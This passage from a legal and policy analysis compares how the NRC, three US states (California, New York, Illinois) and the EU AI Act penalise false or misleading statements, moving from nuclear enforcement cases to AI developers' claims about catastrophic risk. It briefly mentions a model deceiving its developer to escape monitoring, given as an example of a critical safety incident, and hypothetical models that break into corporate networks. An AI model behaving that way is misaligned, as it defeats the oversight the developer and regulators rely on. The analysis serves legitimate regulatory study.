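In a more typical case, an employee skips a check and signs for it anyway. At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, staff on watch repeatedly skipped areas they were supposed to tour, which made the plant's records inaccurate. In April 2019 the NRC issued the plant's operator, Entergy, a Level III notice under 50.9 and a related rule, without a civil penalty.

The NRC handled a more hazardous falsification at the Hatch plant in Georgia in much the same way. A senior radiation protection technician had falsified surveys of radiation and contamination, which the plant uses to decide what protection its workers need. In August 2024 the NRC issued a Level III notice without a penalty, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for that year. The technician probably did not count as a company official, which would have kept the severity level down.

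Other companies settle through mediation, which the NRC offers. If the two sides agree, the NRC issues a confirmatory order that makes the company's promises legally binding, and in return it usually drops the violations and any penalty. Reed College, which runs a small research reactor in Oregon, settled an accuracy case this way in March 2020, according to the NRC's *2020 Reactor Actions*.

The most recent significant reactor case that appears to involve false records also ended in a settlement. In July 2025 the NRC issued a confirmatory order to the Quad Cities plant in Illinois after an event in which a reactor vessel valve was in the wrong position. The NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions* mentions six apparent violations but does not name the rules involved. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* for fiscal 2025 almost certainly describes the same case, though it does not name the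 plant. A senior reactor operator had deliberately submitted inaccurate documents to the plant's system for tracking and fixing problems, and another operator had bypassed steps in a procedure. The company promised wide-ranging corrective action and paid no penalty. The NRC issued notices of violation to two former operators.

The NRC also acts on false records outside power plants. In 2025 it took action against a former radiation safety officer at Hartford Hospital who had deliberately submitted inaccurate survey results after a radioactive spill.

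Contractors can cause the same problem. Employees of Mistras Group, a testing company, falsified calibration certificates for equipment used at nuclear plants. The company settled with the NRC in May 2024 and paid no civil penalty, but courts convicted two former employees and banned them from NRC-licensed work, one for two years and the other for five. Here too, the individuals received heavier formal sanctions than the company.

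### How often the NRC uses the rule

The NRC does not count accuracy violations separately in its annual enforcement reports. Its published case summaries allow a rough count for reactors, limited to escalated actions (broadly, violations at Levels I to III and reactor findings of similar importance).

| Year | Reactor actions listed | Actions whose summary names 10 CFR 50.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 2 (Watts Bar and Reed College) |
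| 2024 | 6 | 1 (Hatch) |
| 2025 | 7 | 0 |

That is three in 23, or about one a year. The true number is probably higher, because a short summary may leave out some of the rules involved, as with Quad Cities. The NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026) listed only one case by mid-March, about poor pump maintenance.

Accuracy cases look even rarer when hospitals, construction firms and other users of radioactive material are included. The NRC took 73 escalated actions of all kinds in 2024. Its public summaries, which exclude security cases, describe more than 40 actions against licensees, and only the Hatch summary mentions an accuracy rule.

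The NRC suspects false statements more often than it takes formal action over them. It opened 47 investigations into suspected material false statements in fiscal years 2021 to 2025, between 6 and 13 each year, with no clear trend. Across all types of wrongdoing, investigators substantiated wilful misconduct in 9 cases in 2024 and did not substantiate it in 41.

The NRC's penalties are small for the nuclear industry. The table shows the total penalties it proposed for all types of violations in three recent years.

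| Year | Escalated actions | Total penalties proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 73 | $283,100 |
| 2024 | 73 | $188,000 |
| 2025 | 71 | $203,400 |

The 2022 figures come from the NRC, and Morgan Lewis reported the 2025 figures. The penalty for the shift manager's interview at Watts Bar was larger than any of these annual totals. The NRC proposed no penalties against reactor licensees in 2024 or 2025.

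There are too few accuracy penalties for an average to be meaningful. Of the six reactor cases since 2019 described above, four ended without a penalty, and the other two cost TVA $145,000 and $303,471. A company that breaches 50.9 will probably pay nothing unless the NRC thinks a senior person lied or the error affected an important decision.

The NRC regards a high proportion of notices without penalties as a good sign, because it believes this shows that most companies find and correct their own violations. But a company with a clean recent record can also avoid a penalty through good corrective work after an NRC inspector finds the problem, so a high proportion doesn't necessarily show that companies are finding their own violations.

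Official figures also understate how long the process takes for the companies and people involved. In 2024 the NRC took an average of 229 days to process cases its investigators had examined, and met its target of 330 days every time. But the NRC starts counting only after the investigation ends, or later if the Justice Department is considering a prosecution. At Watts Bar the investigation alone took nearly three years. Investigators have since become faster, and completed every investigation they closed in fiscal 2025 within 12 months.

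### What the critics say

The harshest official criticism over Davis-Besse was that the NRC had been too willing to accept FirstEnergy's answers. In December 2002 the agency's Inspector General, an independent internal watchdog, concluded that staff had let the plant run into 2002 largely to reduce FirstEnergy's costs. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed that conclusion.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC should have identified and prevented the corrosion. It also criticised how the agency decided to let the plant keep running. The NRC objected that the auditors had not acknowledged how heavily it must rely on companies for complete and accurate information.

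That reply is partly fair. FirstEnergy did deceive the agency, and no regulator can check every claim. But the plant's own files held documents, some dating back to 1994, that contradicted the company's letters, and the NRC had the power to inspect the plant and its records before it agreed to the delay. An accuracy rule does not guarantee that a company's statements are true, and the NRC relied on FirstEnergy's statements when it had good reason to look further.

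Other critics thought the punishment too light. Dennis Kucinich, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, called the $28 million payment "a slap on the wrist" and wanted prosecutors to pursue FirstEnergy's senior executives as well as its mid-level staff. The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* put the parent company's annual income at $878 million, about 31 times the payment. The US attorney, Gregory White, replied that corporations cannot go to prison, only pay penalties. The NRC (2006) defended its "tough, aggressive action" and noted that its fine had been the largest in its history.

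Outsiders can ask the NRC to use its powers, but the agency decides whether to act. In 2010, David Lochbaum, the nuclear specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, petitioned the NRC to order Davis-Besse's operator to show cause, which means to explain why the agency should not act against it. The NRC refused within about three months, according to its *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*.

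### Does enforcement deter false statements?

Judging by Davis-Besse, the NRC's penalties alone would probably not deter a company concerned only with money. The reactor ran for 47 days beyond the end of 2001. A Justice Department official said that the 2006 payment reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had earned by misleading the NRC and delaying its inspections. If the fines of more than $23 million roughly matched that revenue, the plant earned about half a million dollars a day. The $230,000 that the NRC imposed for inaccurate information was therefore about half a day's revenue. Even today's higher daily maximum would be less than a full day's revenue on that estimate.

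FirstEnergy also lost the use of its reactor for about two years, which must have cost far more than either fine. But that loss is weak evidence that the accuracy rule deters lying, because the damaged head would have forced a long shutdown whenever someone found it. An honest answer in September 2001 would have brought the same repairs a few months earlier. Honest cleaning records in 2000, however, might have saved the company much of the expense, because the NRC found that the false ones had allowed the corrosion to continue for an extended period.

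The criminal agreement came closer to removing the profit, but only because investigators could prove that employees had knowingly lied. A company that had merely been careless would have kept most of what it gained.

Individuals have more to fear than companies. A five-year ban can end an engineer's career, and several of the people in these cases also faced prosecution. Since companies can only make false statements through their employees, penalties against individuals may be the stronger deterrent. They may also lead employees to say as little as possible to investigators, much as the commissioners feared in 1987.

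None of this shows how common false statements are. The NRC can count only those it discovers, so a year with few cases may mean that companies were honest or that inspectors missed more. The agency's investigation figures have the same weakness, because an investigation begins only after someone becomes suspicious.

The known cases are also probably not typical. Workers found a hole at Davis-Besse, and the NRC was already examining the startup at Watts Bar when the shift manager gave his interview. In another recent case, an inspector noticed inconsistencies in a licensee's records of its annual contacts with local police. In each case, investigators could check what they had been told against physical evidence, other witnesses or conflicting documents. If a pump never fails, investigators may have no such evidence that its test record is false.

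## What do California, New York and Illinois forbid AI developers to say?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted the same ban on false statements in almost the same words. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its safety framework. All three states excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only California's ban is in force so far. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

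### Which statements the ban covers

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids these statements without naming any audience or medium. It applies to blog posts, newspaper interviews, sales pitches and testimony to a legislature, as well as to the confidential summaries that large developers write for the Office of Emergency Services. A developer that gives a customer false test results breaks the law even if it gave the state accurate ones. The NRC's accuracy rule is narrower in this respect, because it covers only what a company tells the agency and the records it must keep.

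The ban is much narrower in subject, covering only catastrophic risk and large developers' safety frameworks. A developer that lies about how often its model gives bad medical advice, or what it does with users' conversations, may break other laws but not this one. The ban also applies only to statements about the developer's own models, not a competitor's.

The definition of catastrophic risk includes only risks that are "foreseeable and material". Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, but the model can. The developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen this, so there was no catastrophic risk for its announcement to be about. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would exempt many of the false denials that the ban most obviously targets. A better defence would be that the developer had made an honest and reasonable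 mistake.

Exaggerations also count. A company that tried to impress investors by falsely advertising its model as powerful enough to design weapons would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk, just like a company that hid such an ability.

The ban applies to the company that trained the model, not to its staff. A court would presumably treat a chief executive's remarks in an interview as the company's own, but SB 53 does not penalize the executive personally. It has nothing like 10 CFR 50.5, under which the NRC can bar an engineer from nuclear work.

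The part of the ban about safety frameworks is easier to apply, because it concerns what the company did rather than what its model might do. If a framework promises that outside experts will test each new model before release, and the company falsely says they tested the latest one, its own files should be enough to prove the statement false. Proving that a statement about a model's dangers was false may require experts to agree on how dangerous the model is.

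### What "materially false or misleading" means

The full text of SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, does not define "materially". The NRC's test depends on an official reader, which most statements under SB 53 lack, so a court would probably ask whether a reasonable member of the intended audience would have thought the matter important. Under that test, a false claim to have used outside testers would be material if the developer had used none, but not if it had used 11 and claimed 12.

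The word "misleading" extends the ban to half-truths. A developer might write that independent biologists tested its model, but leave out that they found it alarmingly helpful. Every word would be true, but most readers would conclude that the biologists had been reassured. The omission makes the statement misleading. If the developer never mentioned the biologists, it probably would not have made a misleading statement, although it might have broken a separate duty to report the results.

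Opinions are harder to call false. "We believe the risk is low" is plainly false only if the speaker doesn't believe it. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. If courts read SB 53 the same way, adding "we believe" would not protect a developer that calls its model safe without having tested it.

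### The good-faith exception

A statement must be both honest and reasonable to qualify for the exception.

| What the developer did before publishing a false claim that its model cannot help build a biological weapon | Result |
|---|---|
| It ran thorough tests, which missed the ability, and believed the results. | Excused |
| It ran one hasty test, ignored its own staff's warnings about the method, and believed the result. | Breach: honest but unreasonable |
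| It ran thorough tests that found nothing, but its managers had learned by other means that the model had the ability. | Breach: not in good faith |

California's rule is close to a negligence standard. It is more lenient than the nuclear rule, under which honest belief is no defence. The difference is smaller in practice, because the NRC usually imposes no fine for an honest mistake that the company corrects. But the NRC can still record a violation and press the company to fix the cause. California's attorney general can do neither under SB 53 if the statement was honest and reasonable, because such a statement does not breach the ban.

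The science of AI testing is still weak, so a company accused of careless testing can reply that it used the same tests as its competitors. This defence should become less convincing as methods improve. It is also weaker for statements about compliance with a framework, because a company can find out whether it did what it promised without advanced science.

If a developer honestly reports in March that its model is safe and learns in June that it isn't, the exception still covers the March statement, and SB 53 does not require a correction. Repeating the claim in July would be a new, dishonest statement. The law is less clear if the company says nothing new but leaves the March report on its website. The attorney general could argue that the company is making the statement for as long as it publishes it, but the text doesn't explicitly support that reading.

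SB 53 also doesn't say who has to prove good faith when a developer is accused of making a false statement. It assigns the burden of proof only in lawsuits by employees who say their employer punished them for raising concerns. Once such an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. California courts usually expect a party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies, and the legislature put the good-faith exception in a separate paragraph from the ban, so the burden probably falls on the developer. That would help the attorney general a good deal, because the company holds the evidence of what it knew.

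### Who can enforce the ban, and against whom

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer that makes a forbidden statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. The same maximum applies if the developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with its own framework.

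The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, even though the ban covers them. A start-up could raise enough money to train a model above the 10^26 threshold while earning little revenue. If it then lied about the model's dangers, it would break the law but owe no penalty under SB 53. The revenue threshold is based on the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company could remain below it for some months after its sales grew.

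California's Unfair Competition Law, the state's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, may fill part of this gap. It lets public prosecutors sue over business conduct that breaks another law, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. But the basic civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A court order to stop making the claim would probably matter more to a start-up than the penalty.

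SB 53's maximum penalty for large developers, $1 million per violation, is about 2.7 times the NRC's current daily maximum. But the NRC can multiply its penalty by the number of days in serious cases, and SB 53 has no daily penalty. SB 53 also does not specify how to count violations when a company repeats one false claim in ten interviews. One maximum penalty is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, and a much smaller share of the biggest companies' revenue.

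The penalties can also give developers an incentive to lie. Suppose a large developer skips a test it promised in its framework. If it admits this, it gives the attorney general evidence of a framework violation worth up to $1 million. If it falsely claims to have run the test, it commits a second violation and risks up to $2 million in total. If the attorney general always won the maximum, a company that cared only about fines would do better to lie whenever it thought its chance of being caught was below one half. The NRC reduces this problem by giving companies credit for finding and correcting their own violations. SB 53 has no equivalent, though the attorney general could choose to be lenient with a company that reported its own violation.

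### Redactions

SB 53 lets a developer redact parts of the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The ban still applies to the text left after redaction. If a company published the nine tests its model passed and redacted the one it failed, the attorney general could argue that the document was misleading, especially if the company described the missing passage as routine technical detail. The retention rule should preserve the evidence for such a case, but it does not expressly entitle the state to inspect the unredacted version. The attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers or court procedure.

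The five-year retention rule covers information that large developers redact from published documents. They have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments, and the rule doesn't require them to keep the raw test results behind those summaries. A developer could therefore comply with the rule and still have no records that anyone could use to check its claims.

### How California arrived at this wording

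The ban changed a good deal during 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that applied only to large developers, covered only statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and had no good-faith exception. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed at that point to extend the ban to statements about a company's compliance with its own safety protocol, which later became the framework.

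Wiener also agreed to a scale of penalties that took account of both what the company knew and how much danger it created.

| Violation | No material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | Material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to put right a first violation | Up to $100,000 |
| Knowing | Up to $100,000 | Up to $1 million, then up to $10 million for later violations |

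The NRC similarly grades a false statement by its consequences and the speaker's state of mind. Under the July scale, a developer that carelessly published a wrong but harmless figure would have owed at most $10,000, while one that knowingly hid a lethal danger for a second time could have owed up to $10 million.

The July amendments would also have required annual independent audits from 2030 and imposed an accuracy duty on the auditors. An auditor's summary would have had to "fairly present, in all material respects" the outcome, and an auditor could not knowingly misrepresent or omit a material fact. This wording is close to the nuclear rule's. The drafters evidently knew how to prohibit omissions, but chose to do so for auditors and not for developers.

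Legislators had dropped most of this by September. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. They also replaced the scale with a single maximum and made the penalty depend on "severity", so courts must decide how much a company's knowledge should matter.

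Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They complained that a company could owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. The complaint has some merit for the reporting duties, where a late document can be a violation, but much less for the ban on false statements, which already excludes trivial errors and reasonable mistakes.

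### How New York dropped its rule on omissions

New York began with a different rule. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Under it, a large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or regarding documents" that the Act required. Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the old article and adopted California's ban and exception almost word for word.

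| | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Those in or about documents the Act required | Any statement about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework |
| Omissions | Covered if knowing | Not mentioned |
| Mental state | Knowledge | No knowledge needed, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
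| Test records | Keep enough detail for others to repeat the tests | No equivalent |

The amendment weakened the rule in part but also strengthened it. It made developers liable for false safety claims published through carelessness alone, whereas the original required the developer to know the claim was false. The original also covered only what a company said in or about its official documents, so it might not have applied to a false boast in an interview that didn't refer to them.

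The legislature's deletion of the word "omissions" matters more. Under the earlier wording, if a developer knowingly left a dangerous test result out of its safety protocol, New York could have treated the omission as a violation. The attorney general must now show that the omission made some statement misleading, or that the Act required the developer to include the result. A court would probably consider the deletion if asked to read omissions back into the ban.

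New York also dropped duties that would have made a false claim much easier to prove. The original Act required developers to record their specific tests and results and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. It also gave the attorney general access on request to the safety protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required. The original Act was due to take effect on about 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so it was in force for little more than a week at most.

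Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary, suggests that the amendment may make it easier to comply with several states' laws at once. The states' standards are now nearly the same, so a developer can check a statement against them once. But from January, one false post on a company's website could expose the company to a $1 million penalty in each of the three states, even for a first offence.

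### Differences between the three states

Illinois enacted its version, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says it is modelled in significant part on the other two states' laws. The ban and the exception are the same, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the penalties follow New York's.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
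|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Usual deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
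| Independent audits | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |

New York's penalty clause has the same gap as California's and applies only to large frontier developers. The state's attorney general can recover money but no longer has the original Act's express power to seek a court order stopping the violation.

New York has also created a new office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more. California gave no agency a comparable power over developers' safety disclosures. If New York's office required particular test results in a standard form, developers would have less room for vague answers, and the ban on false statements would apply to more claims that could be proved false.

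New York's rule on disclosure statements is the closest thing in these laws to a nuclear-style accuracy duty. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current statement with the office, giving the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. If the company submits false information, the office can, after a hearing, fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it. The clause doesn't require the information to be material or the company to be at fault, and it has no good-faith exception. New York therefore applies a stricter rule to a developer's address than to its claims about biological weapons. The difference is partly sensible, because a company can easily get its address right. But the clause also shows that a state can require an AI developer to correct a filing. The Act lets the office decide what else the statement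 must contain, so the office could ask for more than ownership and contact details.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some duties in Illinois, including the audits, do not start until 2028, later than the ban. In an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to publish a framework also started in 2028. That version would have required large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", a small step towards letting outsiders compare companies' claims.

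### Other bills in Illinois and Congress

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, treated omissions differently. It would have protected developers from liability for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a report on each model. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to let a federal agency study its models. The developer would then have had to certify to the attorney general that the agreement met the bill's conditions, and would have broken the law by making a materially false or misleading statement in that certificate or omitting a material fact from it.

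This omission rule would have been stricter than anything in SB 315's ban and had no good-faith exception, but it covered only one certificate about a contract. A developer would have broken the rule if it certified its agreement without mentioning a clause that stopped the agency from publishing its findings, because the bill required the agreement to allow publication. The rule would not have applied if the developer left a failed weapons test out of its public safety report. The bill set no fine for a false certificate. The more serious consequence would probably have been losing the protection from liability.

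Federal law already punishes some false statements by AI developers. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a general criminal statute, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government, or conceals a material fact from it by a trick or scheme, can go to prison for up to five years. A developer that deliberately gave a federal laboratory false test results could face prosecution. The statute would not normally cover careless errors or false claims made only to the public.

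In Congress, *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, uses the states' definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, including when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A federal law using these definitions could supplement the state bans or replace them, depending on how far Congress overrode state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

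The states have also planned for federal rules that do not override their own. California and New York let a developer follow an approved federal standard in place of the state's rules on reporting incidents, but their bans on false statements still apply. Under the earlier Illinois text, a developer that followed an approved federal standard on incident reports and audits would count as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that it met that standard. A developer could try to argue that this released it from the Illinois ban on false statements, even if the federal standard had no such ban.

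### Does the ban reward silence?

Critics can argue that the ban gives lawyers a reason to delete anything specific from a safety report, because a company cannot be liable for a false statement it never makes. A lawyer might cut "Our model refused 98% of dangerous requests," which could prove false, and keep "We take safety seriously," which almost certainly won't.

The mandatory disclosures answer much of this objection. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. If it leaves one of these out, it has failed to publish a "compliant document" and faces the same maximum penalty as for a lie. The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements, so a developer that honestly forgot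 to include its test results has still broken the law.

The attorney general might even try to use this rule against false reports. SB 53 requires a summary of "the results" of the developer's assessments. If the published results are wrong, the state could argue that the document doesn't contain the results and so doesn't comply, whatever the company believed. A court might well reject this reading because it would leave the good-faith exception with little effect in the documents that matter most. The argument would be stronger against a report that left out a whole assessment than against one with a mistaken number.

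The disclosure rules barely help with smaller developers, which have to publish only basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents, but they don't have to publish anything about catastrophic risk, so they can avoid the ban by not discussing that risk.

Vague statements by large developers are also a problem. The law requires summaries but sets no minimum level of detail. A company could write that it "evaluated biological risks and found them acceptable", and the attorney general would struggle to prove either that this was false or that it wasn't a summary. The framework rules also encourage vagueness, because it is much harder to break a promise to "consider" outside testing, or to lie about keeping it, than a promise to do 200 hours of testing. New York requires a framework to describe the company's approach "in detail",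 which may help a little. California's legislators removed similar wording from SB 53 before they passed it.

The good-faith exception, by contrast, lets a careful company publish a precise figure without fearing a penalty if the figure later proves wrong. This is probably the best argument for the exception, and the NRC's commissioners relied on a similar one in 1987 when they softened their treatment of honest errors. But the exception cannot make a company volunteer bad news, which only a more detailed disclosure rule could do.

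### Does the ban restrict free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects some false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. The justices rejected the idea that falsehood alone removes constitutional protection, but they did not question laws against fraud, perjury or lying to government officials.

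Whether SB 53's ban is constitutional may therefore depend on where a developer speaks. The state has a strong case for applying the ban to the confidential summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, which closely resemble other reports to government. It also has a strong case when a developer tells customers that a product is safer than it is, because the Supreme Court has held since *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) that misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection.

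A harder case would arise if a chief executive wrote, in a newspaper article opposing AI regulation, that the company's models pose no serious danger to the public. That is a statement about catastrophic risk, but it is also part of a political debate, where courts are most reluctant to let governments punish error. The ban does not require the state to show that anyone relied on the statement or suffered harm. A developer could reasonably argue that the threat of a $1 million penalty would discourage companies from joining the debate.

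The good-faith exception probably helps the state here, because it protects the honest and careful speakers courts would worry about most. The limits on subject and materiality also help. If the statement is political rather than commercial, a court might still require the attorney general to prove dishonesty or carelessness, instead of requiring the developer to prove good faith. That would make the ban harder to enforce against political statements, but the state could still use it against false marketing or false reports.

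The duties to disclose may be more vulnerable than the ban, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a state law was probably unconstitutional in part. The law required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. SB 53 requires more factual disclosures, such as test results, but a developer might object that its view of catastrophic risk is also a contested opinion.

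xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has raised a similar objection to a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued. The decision is mildly encouraging for California, but it was a preliminary ruling about compulsory disclosure, and a developer challenging the ban on false statements would have to make a different argument.

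The ban and the disclosure duties in SB 53 are legally separable, so the ban could survive even if a court struck down the duties. It would then be much less useful, because developers could lawfully refuse to discuss catastrophic risk, although they would still be forbidden to lie about it.

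## When does the EU AI Act punish misleading information?

The EU AI Act punishes misleading information mainly when a company gives it in answer to an official request. National authorities can fine a company up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover for a false answer about an AI system. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for a false answer about the model. In both cases the maximum is normally the higher of the two figures. Since August 2026 the Commission has also supervised some AI systems directly, and the lower maximum applies to false answers about those systems. None of these rules covers what a company tells the public.

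### False answers to national authorities and certifiers

Article 99(5) of the Act covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" that a company supplies in reply to a request from a national authority or a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, usually private, that certify some high-risk AI systems before companies sell them. Among the sensitive uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently need a notified body, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, needs one too.

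Suppose a company wants a face-recognition system certified, and the notified body asks how often the system misidentifies people with dark skin. If the company sends results from an old test with unusually clear photographs and doesn't mention this, its answer is misleading. The notified body can't impose a fine, but the national authority or, in some countries, a court can.

Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two ceilings instead of the higher. The 2026 amendments extended this concession to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. For a mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine fell from €7.5 million to €1 million. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 99(5).

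Article 99(5) does not specify what the company must have known. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99* lists intention and negligence among the factors that authorities consider when deciding whether to fine a company and how much, along with the company's profit from the breach and whether it reported the breach itself. Courts will probably require intention or negligence for a fine, although the text alone might allow fines for careful, honest mistakes. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that authorities need to show one or the other to fine a company under the EU's data protection law, which has a similar structure.

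### False answers about general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Article 101* makes the mental state explicit. The Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" failed to comply with a request for information under Article 91, "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". There is no lower ceiling for small companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory face a fine of €15 million. The fine must be proportionate, which should rule that out in practice.

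This is close to California's standard, but the Commission must find intention or negligence before it can fine anyone, while a developer in California probably has to prove that the good-faith exception applies.

Article 101 does not require the false information to be material. A provider that carelessly gave the wrong date for a test would still have supplied incorrect information. The Commission would be unlikely to pursue such an error, because it must consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of a breach when it sets a fine, but it could. Under the nuclear rule and the American state laws, an immaterial error is not a breach.

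The wording also leaves some doubt about whether a fine depends on a request. Read literally, "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" could cover a false report that the Commission never asked for. The phrase is probably better read as covering only replies to requests. Article 91 requires each request to warn the provider of the Article 101 fines for false information, which suggests that the legislators had replies in mind.

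The Commission has another way to punish a false report that it did not request. Article 101 also lets it fine providers, up to the same maximum, for breaching their other duties under the Act. For example, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. If a provider knew that its model had broken into five companies' networks but reported only one, the Commission could argue that it had not properly reported the incident.

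### False answers about a provider's own AI systems

The 2026 amendments created a third route. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. It would normally supervise a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those used in critical infrastructure and the courts.

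Article 99(5) sets the maximum fine for a company that gives the AI Office false information about one of these systems in reply to a request. Oddly, a company that makes both a model and a chatbot risks 3% of its turnover if it lies to the AI Office about the model, but only 1% if it lies about the chatbot. The boundary between model and chatbot will sometimes be hard to draw, because a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a poison may come partly from the model's training and partly from filters the company added around it.

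### How the Commission requests information about a model

In August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Suppose the Commission asks a developer to list every outside organisation that tested its latest model before release and to summarise what each found. Suppose also that four organisations tested the model, and one found that it could break into a corporate network without human help.

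The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", which is less formal. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers had not received requests because the Commission had already been talking to them closely. If the Commission does send a request, the European Commission's *Article 91* requires it to state:

- the legal basis and purpose of the request
- the information the Commission wants
- the deadline
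- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The people legally authorised to represent the company must supply the answer. Its lawyers may do so instead, but the company remains fully responsible and can still be fined if what they send is wrong.

The developer could break the rule in three ways. If it writes that none of the four testers found a serious problem, its answer is incorrect. If it lists only the three that found nothing, its answer is incomplete. If it lists all four but describes the worrying test only as "affected by technical difficulties", its answer is misleading, even though the testers did lose access for an hour on the first day.

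Article 91 says the provider "shall supply" the information, without distinguishing between voluntary and binding requests. Under the new rules on AI systems, which do distinguish between them, the AI Office can ask for information about a system by "simple request", which the company may ignore, or by a formal decision, which it must answer. Any answer to a simple request must still be correct and not misleading. A company that defies a decision risks daily penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

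The amendments are slightly inconsistent about incomplete replies to simple requests. A simple request must include a warning about fines for incorrect or misleading information. It does not have to mention fines for incomplete information, even though the article on fines covers incomplete replies to any request. It would be strange to fine a company for an incomplete reply when it did not have to reply at all. But the Commission could call an incomplete reply misleading if it gave a false impression.

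In practice, the Commission seems to be using two steps for models as well. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reported that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request and then fine the company for failing to reply. Calling a request "simple" shouldn't protect a company that replies falsely, because Article 101 makes no exception for simple requests.

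### From a false answer to a fine

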